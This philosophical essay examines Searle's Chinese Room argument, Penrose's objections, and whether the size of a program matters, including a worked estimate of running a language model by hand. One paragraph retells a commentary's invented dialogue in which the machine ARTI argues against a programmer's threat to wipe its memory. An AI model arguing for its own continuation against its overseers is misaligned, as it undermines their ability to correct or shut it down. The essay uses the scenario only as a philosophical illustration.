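Penrose's remark about the person's awareness, which leaves an opening for the virtual mind reply, does not depend on complexity. This makes it harder to explain why he finds the argument persuasive for small programs. If someone could run an algorithm without noticing its awareness, then their noticing none is weak evidence that the program lacks it, whether the program is small or large. Presumably the argument is persuasive for SAM for another reason. One can read through thirty pages of restaurant script and find nothing that looks like understanding, but nobody could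 do that with a program that conversed like a native speaker.

In a draft review of the book for the magazine *Reason*, McCarthy (1990) accused both Searle and Penrose of confusing the capabilities of a computer with those of its program. A time-shared computer runs several programs at once, possibly with quite different abilities, so we can infer little about what a program "understands" from what the hardware understands. The criticism fits Searle better than Penrose, who allowed in his summary that an algorithm might have an awareness that the person lacks. McCarthy also held that a program can relate to certain facts much as a human who understands them does, because both can use the facts to accomplish similar tasks. Penrose would not have accepted this as sufficient, because he regarded consciousness as an objective physical attribute that a thing may have or lack regardless of the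 tasks it can perform.

Penrose nevertheless took behaviour seriously as evidence. He compared Turing's test to an astronomer estimating the mass of a distant star. The star has its mass whatever the astronomer concludes, but the astronomer must use the methods available. People normally judge from conversation that others are conscious. Penrose thought that, until there is a better theory of consciousness, the case for treating passing the test as a valid indication of thought or understanding is "fairly strong".

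This may be why size mattered to him. A few right answers about a restaurant are weak evidence of understanding, and Searle's story easily outweighs them. A program that withstood long, searching questioning would provide much stronger evidence, which Searle's argument would have to overcome. Penrose guessed that no computer of the present kind could properly pass the test, at least in the foreseeable future. He made that guess three decades before large language models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as writing college essays and passing professional examinations, so a program that could withstand such questioning is no longer so remote.

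Jeffery Johnson, R. H. Ettinger and Timothy Hubbard imagined such a case in their commentary on Penrose. A programmer called Babbage, who has read Searle and Penrose, threatens to wipe the memory of his machine, ARTI, unless it can convince him that it is conscious. ARTI complains that Babbage takes the Chinese Room so seriously that anything it says has to be meaningless squiggles and squoggles. The commentators were agnostic about whether anyone could build such a machine, but said they would certainly regard it as conscious. Although an invented dialogue is not evidence that a computer could talk like this, it illustrates a consequence of accepting Searle's argument, which is that no conversation, however impressive, could count against it. Penrose avoided this consequence in 1990 by treating the argument as inconclusive.

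Penrose was still unsympathetic to strong AI. He ended his summary by saying that it is in some sense "obvious" that mere computation cannot evoke consciousness, and that a child can see this. He also thought that defenders of strong AI had not explained what it means to implement an algorithm. If the material that carries out the steps is irrelevant, he asked, why is any material needed, and might a printed description of the procedure be conscious without anyone following it? In Searle's scenario, the equivalent question is whether the unopened rule book understands Chinese. Defenders of strong AI can say no, because they attribute understanding to the running of a program, but they then face Hayes's question of what counts as running one.

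Penrose even argued against the idea that complexity produces consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a much higher density of neurons than the cerebral cortex, and he estimated that it has perhaps half as many neurons in total. It performs extremely complex tasks, yet seems to work as an unconscious automaton. If so, complexity is not sufficient for consciousness. It might still be necessary, which is all that Penrose's question about a critical amount had suggested. Defenders of strong AI can accept the example too, because they think consciousness depends on running the right program, not just a complicated one.

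Sloman (1992), in *The emperor's real mind*, objected to Penrose and Searle's emphasis on algorithms. He argued that an intelligent system's architecture does more to explain its mental capabilities, and that what makes something intelligent is how it does things rather than what it does. If he is right, the amount of complication is probably the wrong thing to measure, since two equally long programs can be organised very differently. Sloman also distinguished eight versions of strong AI. He thought that the excessively strong versions Penrose and Searle attacked were not worth defending or attacking, and that weaker ones remained problematic. Refuting the strongest versions would therefore leave much unsettled.

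### A room the size of India

Penrose returned to the subject in "Consciousness, Computation, and the Chinese Room", a chapter in a 2002 collection marking the argument's twenty-first anniversary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He thought this showed how implausible it is that carrying out an algorithm involves "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that does not affect the consciousness of the person doing it. The encyclopedia reports that he concluded the argument refutes strong AI.

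This is a stronger verdict than "by no means conclusive". In 1990 Penrose said that logic does not rule out an awareness the person fails to notice. In the later chapter he said that an unnoticed understanding is very implausible. These reasons are compatible, since something can be logically possible and still hard to believe, but he gave the implausibility more weight in the later chapter. If "refutes" means showing that strong AI cannot be true, the implausibility of one of its consequences is not enough.

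The larger room partly addresses the worry that Searle's scenario works only for small programs, because hundreds of millions of people could run a far larger program than one person could. But it does not rule out a critical amount of complication, and it makes each person's ignorance less informative. Someone who runs the whole of SAM at least sees every rule the program uses, whereas a participant in India might only pass on a digit. The encyclopedia describes Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours on small pieces of binary arithmetic. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist takes this as proof that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking is not thinking. But the students' ignorance does not establish that, because they would have been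 just as unaware of the translation if the stadium as a whole had understood Portuguese.

Jack Copeland made a similar objection to the "Chinese Gym", a version in which many people share the processing. He said that the fallacy of moving from part to whole is "even more glaring" there than in Searle's original. In the same collection as Penrose's chapter, Taylor imagined slaves carrying out the program. Rapaport observed that in this version no single person can say, as Searle could, that *he* doesn't understand Chinese although Chinese is being understood. Either the whole system understands or nothing does. Searle relied on that first-person report, and without it the argument rests on the impression that a crowd is the wrong sort of thing to understand a story. Defenders of strong AI do not have to trust that impression.

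Penrose may not have changed his mind between 1990 and 2002. According to Times Higher Education's *Output* (2003), a review of the collection, his chapter contained enough reprinted material to require a formal acknowledgement to an earlier publisher, so the passage about India may be older than the book. Penrose rejected strong AI throughout. The only reason the encyclopedia reports for his more favourable verdict on the room is implausibility, which does not answer his own question about complexity.

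### Could a computer simulate a brain?

Searle was prepared to accept that a computer could in principle simulate the activity of a conscious brain. He denied only that the simulation would itself be conscious. Penrose denied that a computer could properly simulate such a brain at all. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he set out four positions, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, quotes in a review of the book. In slightly shortened form they are:

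- A: All thinking is computation, and merely carrying out the appropriate computations evokes conscious awareness.
- B: Awareness is a feature of the brain's physical action. A computer can simulate any physical action, but the simulation cannot by itself evoke awareness.
- C: Appropriate physical action evokes awareness, and no computer can even properly simulate this action.
- D: Neither physics, computation nor any other part of science can explain awareness.

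Position A is strong AI, B is the view that Penrose had attributed to Searle in 1990, and C is Penrose's own. If the Chinese Room argument succeeds, it rules out A, but it gives no reason to prefer C to B, because it has no bearing on whether a computer can simulate a brain. Penrose needed a separate argument about the limits of computation to establish C.

Penrose argued that a brain could obey exact physical laws and still be impossible to simulate on a computer, because a rule can be mathematically precise without being computable. One of his examples was the question of whether copies of a given finite set of polygons can cover an infinite flat surface. The question has a definite answer for every set, but no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. He suggested that some undiscovered law of physics might also be uncomputable, and that the brain makes use of it. He thought the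 most likely place for such a law was the poorly understood boundary between quantum physics, which governs very small things, and the classical physics of everyday objects. He tentatively proposed that the law might affect how connections between neurons grow and shrink.

Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, agreed that the dynamics of the brain might be uncomputable, but pointed out that mental processes might still be computable. He gave the example of a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a single binary digit. The equations describing a flip-flop are probably uncomputable, he wrote, yet some systems built from flip-flops perform computable calculations. Chalmers made much the same point in his commentary on Penrose, saying that neurons might behave algorithmically even if electrons do not. Uncomputable physics would therefore support Penrose's argument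 only if it made mental processes uncomputable too.

Doyle's example also bears on a later dispute between Penrose and Searle. According to Times Higher Education, Searle had accused Penrose of moving illegitimately between levels of description, and had said that at a trivial level everything is a digital computer. Penrose replied in the 2002 chapter that Searle's argument was "simply wrong", because computability is an absolute mathematical notion that does not depend on the level of description. He was right about the mathematics, since redescribing a problem does not make it computable. But one can describe a flip-flop by its continuous physical behaviour or by the digit it stores. These are different problems, and one may be computable when the other is not. Searle's concern about levels is therefore harder to dismiss than Penrose suggested.

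Penrose called Searle's position tenable but not very helpful, because it did not explain why brains seem to evoke mental qualities when they carry out algorithms and electronic computers supposedly do not. The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed Penrose's book in The New York Review of Books in March 1990. He understood Penrose to say that Searle thought a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors and not neurons. In a letter to the Review, Searle denied holding this view and restated his position about causal powers.

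The letter corrects Maynard Smith by not restricting consciousness to neurons. It doesn't fully answer Penrose, because nobody can say what the relevant powers are. But Penrose's own theory had a similar gap, and he admitted that "we totally lack the physical understanding" to build a conscious device even in principle.

Penrose was sceptical about AI partly because it is hard to see how merely carrying out a computation could produce an inner life. By 1994 he was proposing that consciousness depends on a process involving quantum gravity in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. Chalmers asked why such a process should give rise to consciousness any more than a computation should, and thought neither proposal was appreciably better than the other. His objection weakens one natural reaction to the Chinese Room. Many readers cannot see how shuffling paper could amount to a mind,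 but they might be equally puzzled by a full description of the brain, which plainly does have a mind.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose based his case against computation mainly on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. If such a system is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a Gödel statement, which the system can neither prove nor disprove but which anyone who trusts the system can see is true. An algorithm for generating mathematical truths corresponds to a formal system. Penrose argued that if mathematicians judge truth by following an algorithm, they must all follow essentially the same one, because a correct argument that convinces one mathematician will convince the others once they grasp it. If they knew this algorithm and knew it was valid, they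 could construct its Gödel statement and see that it was true, although the algorithm could not establish it. The algorithm would therefore have to be too complicated or obscure for them ever to know it was valid. Penrose found this absurd, because mathematicians build their results from simple and obvious steps, and he concluded that they do not discover mathematical truth merely by using an algorithm.

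Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can do things that no computer program can. Searle instead supposed that a program gives faultless answers and asked whether anything then understands them. McCarthy noted this difference, writing that the Chinese Room argument is about whether a program's performance counts as intelligence, not about what programs can do.

The theorem therefore cannot repair the weakest point in Searle's argument. Suppose a critic says that the whole system might understand the hamburger story even though the person does not. Showing that the system cannot prove a certain statement of arithmetic would not answer the critic, since a reader can understand the story without being able to prove anything in arithmetic. If Penrose could show that no program can converse like a native speaker, there would be no program for the person in the room to run. That would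 be a serious problem for strong AI even without Searle's argument. If Penrose's argument fails, Searle's is unaffected.

Most logicians and philosophers who replied to Penrose focused on whether mathematicians can know that their own methods are sound. Martin Davis noted that an algorithm can produce the Gödel statement, so any insight needed is in seeing that the axioms are consistent, and great logicians, including Frege, Church and Quine, had proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Chalmers traced the main weakness of a newer version of the argument, in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, to the assumption that we know with certainty that we are sound. Together with some plausible further assumptions, this leads to a contradiction whether or not our reasoning is computational, so Penrose could not attribute the contradiction to the assumption that it is computational.

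### Meaning as distinct from consciousness

Penrose was mainly concerned with consciousness, which he called the central mental quality, but he also drew a conclusion about meaning. He argued that people can see that a Gödel statement is true because they understand what its symbols are supposed to mean, whereas the formal system only manipulates them. He took this to show that no formal scheme can capture truth, meaning and mathematical insight, and said that meaning too *appears* not to be algorithmic.

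This sounds much like Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, but Searle held that the symbols could mean nothing to a computer even if all its answers were right. Penrose's argument depends on a question that the system cannot answer, so it would give him no reason to deny that a program's symbols have meaning if its answers were as good as those of someone who understood them.

Two critics questioned whether using the meaning of symbols takes a person beyond computation. The psychologist Alan Garnham, in another commentary on Penrose, described Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that everyday reasoning relies on meaning. Johnson-Laird had written computer programs that reason this way, and Garnham saw nothing to stop such programs from producing insightful solutions. Rapaport, replying to the 2002 chapter, suggested that a person or a computer could use two formal systems, one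 to derive formulas by rules of proof and the other to work out whether a formula is true of the structure it describes. The second might find a formula true that the first could not prove, even though both only manipulate symbols.

Rapaport's suggestion does not get around Gödel's theorem, because no program can settle the truth of every statement of arithmetic. Still, it weakens the inference that because we used the meaning, we did something no symbol system could do. Searle would reply that neither system attaches any meaning to its symbols, but that reply comes from his own argument and is not supported by Penrose's.

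The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, also commenting on Penrose, thought that a difficulty about meaning arises well outside mathematics. He gave the example of a judge who uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The judge needs a prior probability of guilt, but the suspect may be a single parent, a young professional and a weightlifter, and each group may give a different figure. Someone has to decide which group is relevant before calculating, and Gigerenzer found it hard to see how a further algorithm could make that judgment. This is a reasonable doubt about mechanical decision-making, but his not knowing of such an algorithm does not show that none can exist.

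Penrose came nearest to a theory of reference when he proposed that consciousness involves some kind of contact with a timeless world of mathematical concepts, and that mathematicians can communicate properly only when each of them makes this contact. Garnham objected that this explains their agreement by something more obscure, because they would still have to interpret that world in the same way. Even if Penrose was right about mathematics, his proposal would not explain how a word comes to stand for a physical thing such as a hamburger, a connection that Searle said the person in the room had no way to discover.

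## Is it a mistake to reason from small programs to large ones?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed claims that machines would never do certain things, such as fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, each served one narrow purpose, and their behaviour varied little, so people assumed that all machines had to be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limitations came from the very small storage capacity of most machines.

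Critics have suspected Searle of a fallacy of extrapolation, in which he reached a sound verdict on small, simple programs and applied it without justification to vastly larger ones. Size does sometimes change how a system behaves, as in Turing's example of an atomic pile. Below a critical size, a neutron that enters the pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether minds had anything similar, and whether machines could have it too. Penrose similarly suggested that consciousness might need a critical amount of complexity.

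The extrapolation charge is separate from the charge that Searle reasons from a part to the whole. The part-to-whole charge concerns a single room, in which the person does not understand Chinese and Searle concludes that the person, the rule book and the paper together do not either. The extrapolation charge concerns an inference from one room, running SAM, to another, running a program that passes for a native speaker. Someone could extrapolate without confusing a part with the whole, for example by inspecting every part of SAM, establishing that the whole system understood nothing about restaurants, and concluding that no program would ever understand anything.

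### A sample of programs, or a proof about all of them

On one reading, Searle's argument is inductive: SAM and the other programs of its time do not understand stories, so no program will. The extrapolation charge succeeds against this argument. A few programs like SAM support a prediction about similar programs, but hardly about one that is a million times larger and that nobody wrote line by line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andy Clark made a similar objection in 1991. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong to say the same of programs modelled on networks of neurons. Clark's reason was their flexible internal structure, not simply their size.

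Searle intended a more general argument, whose main premise covers every program. A person could run any program without thereby understanding Chinese, so no program, whatever its size, is enough for understanding it. Similarly, a proof about a triangle on the blackboard holds for every triangle if it uses only what all triangles have in common. On the general reading, SAM is likewise an illustration rather than evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle's 1980 remark that he could have "any formal program you like", and from the start he extended the argument to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer. Searle (1990) repeated in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* that the argument applies to any computational system.

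Searle's account of strong AI also makes the extrapolation charge harder to defend. He wrote that strong AI claims a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not just that it might be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running the right program. So a critic who believes in a critical size has to say that, above this size, running the right program guarantees understanding in anything that runs it, including a person working with a pencil. A critic who says only that some large computers may turn out to understand has not contradicted Searle's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt drew a similar distinction in 2002. They granted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes Turing's test necessarily understands. But they thought he had not refuted "empirical strong AI", the thesis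 that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly meets our ordinary criteria for understanding.

Searle's 1990 article appeared in *Scientific American* beside an opposing one, *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), and the two sides disagreed about the importance of size. Searle had described a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of a neural network. The Churchlands replied that a network on the scale of a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and that if someone assembled such a system and copied the brain's pathways faithfully, we should assume that it would think. Searle granted that mental features might emerge from the size and complexity of such a crowd, but said that this would have "nothing to do with computation". He argued that one person can do, step by step, any computation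 that many people can do at once, so if doing the computation is not enough to make that person understand Chinese, it is not enough to make the crowd understand it either.

This is a good reason to think that the number of people makes no difference to strong AI. It does not show that the size of the program makes no difference, because the one person would be running the same enormous program as the crowd. Searle's reasoning also assumes that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does, which the systems reply disputes. The simplest form of the extrapolation charge does not apply to the general argument, because that argument is not a prediction from a sample. But people may accept its premises only because they are imagining a small case, and that question remains open.

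### A magnet in a dark room

The Churchlands tried to show that this can happen with a parody of Searle's argument. In the 1860s, shortly after James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a sceptic imagines a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down by hand. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should contain light, but it is pitch-black. The sceptic concludes that electric and magnetic forces can never be enough for light, however anyone moves them.

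The sceptic is right that the room is dark but wrong to conclude that light is not electromagnetic waves. Visible light oscillates several hundred trillion times a second. A hand might move a magnet up and down once a second, which is too slow by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The resulting waves are some 300,000 kilometres long and far too weak for an eye to detect. In Churchland and Churchland's story, the sceptic answers impatiently that frequency is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything Maxwell's theory says is essential to light. Maxwell could truthfully reply that the room is full of light of a very feeble grade, but his audience would laugh at him.

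Searle's room is also absurdly slow, and he too insists that speed is irrelevant. The Churchlands concluded that he cannot infer, from the fact that the room appears to lack understanding, that manipulating symbols could never produce it. They added that clever people have often mistaken the limits of their imagination for the limits of nature. George Berkeley, for instance, found it unintelligible that waves in the air could by themselves be sound. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they expected little from programs that manipulate symbols by rules, but they based this on how badly such programs performed at tasks like recognising objects.

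Searle answered that the two cases differ because the electromagnetic theory of light describes entirely physical causes, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no physical powers. They can only bring about the next step of the program when a machine runs it. He saw no need to wait for further research into the powers of 0s and 1s, because their only relevant properties are abstract ones that we already know. He argued that the comparison with magnets fails if the Churchlands mean the abstract program, which has no causal powers. The comparison may hold if they mean the physics of the machine that runs the program, but proponents of strong AI hold that this physics does not matter.

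The dilemma leaves out the option that defenders of strong AI are most likely to choose. They attribute understanding to a running program, and everything that runs a given program shares a pattern in which each state causes the next. Unlike a text, this pattern is physical, but it can occur in different materials. Searle concedes that symbols cause the next step when the machine is running, so defenders can say that such a pattern might have effects nobody has yet worked out.

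Searle had better grounds for doubting that the cases are alike. Maxwell's theory related a wave's frequency to its behavior, and physicists could check whether electromagnetic waves behaved as light does. Nobody has a comparable theory of how computation gives rise to meaning, or of what would have to increase, and by how much, before understanding appeared. The magnet example gives us good reason to distrust the apparent lack of understanding in the Chinese Room, but no reason to expect that a larger or faster room would understand. Searle also thought no experiment could show that it would, because he regarded it as a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

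### Intuition pumps and slow thinkers

Dennett had made a more general complaint in his 1980 commentary. He called the room an "intuition pump", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning a story that makes a conclusion feel obvious. Such stories can be useful, but the feeling may come from how the teller arranged the details. By 2013 Dennett was calling the argument "clearly fallacious and misleading". Block also thought that the argument's force depended on our intuitions that certain things do not think, and that we can and sometimes should overrule such intuitions.

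The slowness of the Chinese Room may be affecting the verdict. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out what is happening around it fast enough to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complicated it is. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker used the luminous room to make a different point about speed. The sceptic slows the waves until people can no longer see them as light, and Searle slows mental computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, which is normally much faster. Pinker thought Searle was only exploring the English word "understand", which people are reluctant to use outside its stereotypical conditions, and that nothing of scientific importance was at stake.

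Dennett and Pinker make different claims. If Pinker is right, the slow room may understand Chinese although people refuse to say so. If Dennett is right, the slow room lacks intelligence, but a fast computer running the same program might have it. Dennett's claim would protect fast computers from Searle's argument, but it would also concede Searle's point as he stated it. Searle was arguing against the view that running the right program is enough for understanding, however and on whatever one runs it, and that view is false if the program must also run fast enough.

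Maudlin concluded in his 1989 paper that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle was writing about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. This seems right about understanding. It is also partly compatible with Dennett's account, because he measured speed against a creature's surroundings, and people are quick enough for theirs. But a defender of strong AI who agrees with Maudlin has to accept that the room might understand a story over many thousands of years. That sounds ridiculous, although if Pinker is right, that reaction is not much evidence against it.

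Other stories produce the opposite feeling. In 1984 Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew that it was receiving neurotransmitters and releasing them to its neighbours. He argued that these neurons would wrongly find it implausible that their joint activity could produce someone who understood English. Pinker cited a science fiction story whose aliens cannot believe that humans think, because human heads contain only meat. Paul Thagard proposed that every philosophical thought experiment has an equal and opposite one. Cole's example shows that whoever carries out the steps of a process, in a small system or a large one, may be badly placed to judge what those steps together produce. It does not show that the room understands anything.

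### What the scenario leaves out

In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper thought the trouble was that Searle had described too little. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this the fallacy of "undersupposing". The designer of a thought experiment is not specific enough, so readers fill in the missing details without noticing. If they fill them in differently, they end up arguing about words. Damper believed this explained more than twenty years of inconclusive argument about the room.

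Damper noted that Searle did not explain, among other things, how the program works inside, how it handles general knowledge about the world, or how it answers questions that depend on the conversation so far, such as "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" Searle could not supply these details because nobody knew how to write such a program. One could reply that believers in strong AI ought to supply them. Damper anticipated this reply and pointed out that Searle had taken Schank's work as his example of the best programs of the day, although no program based on scripts had any hope of passing Turing's test.

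Damper's sharper point was that Searle claims to know what it would be like for a person to run this program from memory, and assumes that his readers know it too. Hofstadter had accused Searle in 1980 of inviting readers to identify with a non-human whom he passes off as a human, since no human has anything like the speed and power required. Damper compared the question to Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. Nagel wrote that when we try to extrapolate from our own case to the bat's, we cannot complete the extrapolation, and have only a schematic idea. Damper thought the same was true of a person who had memorised the whole program, so on his view Searle was extrapolating from ordinary people to an extraordinary one.

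John Preston had dismissed such worries in his introduction to the 2002 collection on the argument, because he considered human limitations irrelevant in principle. Sorensen would partly support him, since Sorensen thinks "too far-fetched" is usually a poor objection to a thought experiment. The missing details hardly matter to Searle's claim that a person can apply the rules without knowing what the shapes mean. This holds for any rules that a person can apply by shape alone. The details matter much more to his claim that nothing else in the room understands. That claim will seem obvious to a reader who pictures a book of stock replies, but may not to one who pictures a detailed working model of a Chinese speaker's knowledge. Damper's complaint about missing programs is also weaker now that language models converse fluently in Chinese, because one can at least say which program the person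 is supposed to be running.

Mark Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, challenged even the claim that the person could run any program. He thought Searle relied on the Church-Turing thesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that someone could compute by following fixed rules. The thesis is about functions, that is, which output goes with which input. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, just as two people can get the same total by adding a list of numbers from the top or from the bottom. So the thesis may guarantee that a person with enough paper could produce the same Chinese answers as any computer, but it does not follow that the person would be running the computer's program. Sprevak concluded that one can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. Sprevak's criticism is unusual because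 he agrees with Searle that there is no understanding of any kind in the room, as Filipovic (2017) points out in *Chinese room and program identity*.

A defender of Searle can answer that the person could reproduce the computer's steps as well as its answers, by working through a description of the computer and writing down its state after each step. The remaining question is whether stepping through a program like this counts as running it. McCarthy and Perlis, who opposed Searle, thought it quite ordinary in computing for one program to carry out another. Denying that it counts would also raise doubts about neural networks, which, as Searle noted in 1990, people usually ran on computers that perform one step at a time. Few would say that those networks were not running. Sprevak's objection does show that "any formal program you like" is a substantial assumption. But anyone who uses the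 objection to defend strong AI has to explain, as Hayes had to, what is missing when a person goes through every step.

### Running a language model by hand

Critics of strong AI need only a possible case, but the possible case is far from the one readers imagine. Suppose that a language model has 49 billion active parameters, which are the numbers, adjusted in training, that it uses to produce any one token (a word or a piece of a word). As a rule of thumb, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 98 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token. They would need about 310,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed, to produce an answer of a hundred tokens.

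The rule book would be just as hard to handle. If each of its 49 billion numbers could be printed as a single character, the book would fill about 23 million pages, compared with thirty for SAM's restaurant script. More people could do the calculations faster. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work equally and nobody had to wait for anyone else, they could produce a token about every twelve seconds. Each person would do about a dozen sums per token and pass on the results, knowing as little about the conversation as Mickevich's students knew about Portuguese.

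None of this refutes the general argument, because a short life and a limited memory are not obstacles in principle. The language model case even strengthens the claim that the person does not understand. Someone who follows a rule for "squiggle squiggle" at least handles Chinese characters, and might start to notice patterns in them. A person running the language model would spend 3,100 years multiplying and adding to produce perhaps half a word, and would handle characters only at the start, when turning the question into numbers, and again at the end.

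Searle's claim that nothing else in the room understands Chinese is less secure when the program is large. Someone who runs SAM can grasp the whole program, but nobody who ran the language model by hand would have a clear idea of what the whole process amounted to. People who feel sure that nothing in that room could understand Chinese are probably picturing a desk, a book and some slips of paper, as if the program were as small as SAM. Searle's general premise covers every program, but much of the confidence that nothing else in the room understands comes from imagining a small one, and the charge of extrapolation is fair against that confidence.

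### A rule book for sums

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up its answers. If the test has a maximum length, only finitely many conversations could take place, so in principle someone could store a sensible reply for every point in every one of them. The machine would only find the right entry. Its answers might be faultless, but it does not seem to understand anything, so Block's example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that good answers are enough for understanding.

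Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimated that a table covering conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's machine is logically possible, which is enough for a point about the meaning of "understand". But no one will ever build it, so a real program that converses well must work in some other way.

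The computer scientist Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, used this kind of reasoning against Searle. He replaced Chinese conversation with a task that people understand completely. In his "summation room", a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. One possible rule book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses each number in turn to find the right place at the next level, then copies out the total printed at the last one. Levesque agreed that someone who did this would not be adding, even if they had memorised the book. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it could not exist either. Storing only some of the answers would not help. With 10²⁰ of them, which he put at about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, the chance of finding a randomly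 chosen list in the book would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

A different book does the job in a few pages, with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of any two single digits and instructions for using it. To add 7 to 58, written as 058, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. They keep the 5 and carry the 1. They look up 1 and 5 and find 06, so they keep the 6 and carry the 0. Then they look up 0 and 0 and find 00. The digits they kept, read from left to right, give 065. Following further instructions, they work down a column of twenty digits in this way, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest into the next column to the left.

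Levesque claimed that a person who memorised this book would really have learned to add, not just to imitate someone who can. They might not realise it, since the book could use unfamiliar symbols and never mention numbers. Larger tables would not change this. Someone with a table for pairs of two-digit numbers would still be adding, but in base 100. Size does affect what correct answers show. A stored table could handle sums of two ten-digit numbers, so correct answers to those would not show that anyone was adding. No table is big enough for sums of twenty such numbers, and the only practical way to do them is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together.

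Searle assumes that someone could memorise a rule book that yields perfect Chinese conversation and still not know Chinese. Levesque replied that no such book exists. He argued that it is impossible to fake something as simple as adding twenty numbers, so there is no reason to think an unrestricted conversation would be easier to fake. In 2026 Choi made a related argument about a room that anyone can ask, in Chinese, what 7,823 plus 4,567 is. There are infinitely many such questions and only finitely many pages, so the arithmetic part of the rule book must contain a method rather than a list of answers. Levesque's finite count is enough for this argument without Choi's appeal to infinity, because nobody could ask about numbers too long to write down, and human speakers could not answer such questions either.

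These arguments correct a misleading impression of the room, since Searle's talk of squiggles and squoggles suggests a book that pairs each question with its answer. A program that converses well must break up what it receives, use the same procedures on many different inputs, and somehow store facts about hamburgers in a form that serves for countless questions about them. The size of the task therefore makes its structure different from that of Block's machine. But Searle also had in mind programs that work by a method rather than by looking up answers. SAM was one, and he denied that it understood anything.

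Even the right kind of method may not amount to understanding. Adding is a favourable case for Levesque, because someone who reliably carries out the procedure has done all that adding requires. Understanding a story about a hamburger seems also to require knowing what the word "hamburger" refers to. Kaernbach's participants had mastered a disguised kind of arithmetic without knowing that the letters stood for numbers. In Levesque's terms, they may have known how to do arithmetic. But Searle's person could know how to produce Chinese answers in that sense and still be unable to tell which characters refer to a hamburger on the table in front of them.

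Levesque's last step is also an inference from a simple case to a complicated one. He showed that a table cannot imitate addition, and reasonably inferred that it cannot imitate conversation either. But a conversation might instead come from a compact and ingenious method that handles words well without attaching any meaning to them, which is how Searle would describe any successful program. Levesque admitted that, at our current level of understanding, we can describe only vaguely what the Chinese book would contain.

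Choi tried to settle part of the question by defining what it means for a system to know a subject. Under this definition, a system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit. If the description has to grow with the answers, the system only memorises or computes. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length therefore does not know addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit, whereas a short program that adds numbers of any length does. The definition usefully separates storing answers from having a general method. Choi set consciousness aside and left understanding for another paper, so the definition does not by itself contradict Searle. Searle could agree that the short program knows addition in this sense and still say that it understands nothing, as he said of his adding machine.

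## A program that copies a brain neuron by neuron

Levesque could describe exactly what a rule book for sums would contain, but only vaguely what a Chinese one would. The brain simulator reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids this difficulty by proposing a program that copies a working brain. Suppose the program simulates every nerve firing, in the right order, in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it, rather than using scripts about restaurants. The machine may even run many programs in parallel, as the brain seems to. If this machine does not understand the story, it is hard to see why the Chinese speaker does, since the same sequence of events takes place at the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell affects another.

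A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain is the hardest to dismiss of all the programs the person might run. If consciousness needs a critical amount of complexity, as Penrose suggested, a faithful copy should be complex enough. The copy would also have the brain's organisation, which Sloman thought mattered more than any particular algorithm.

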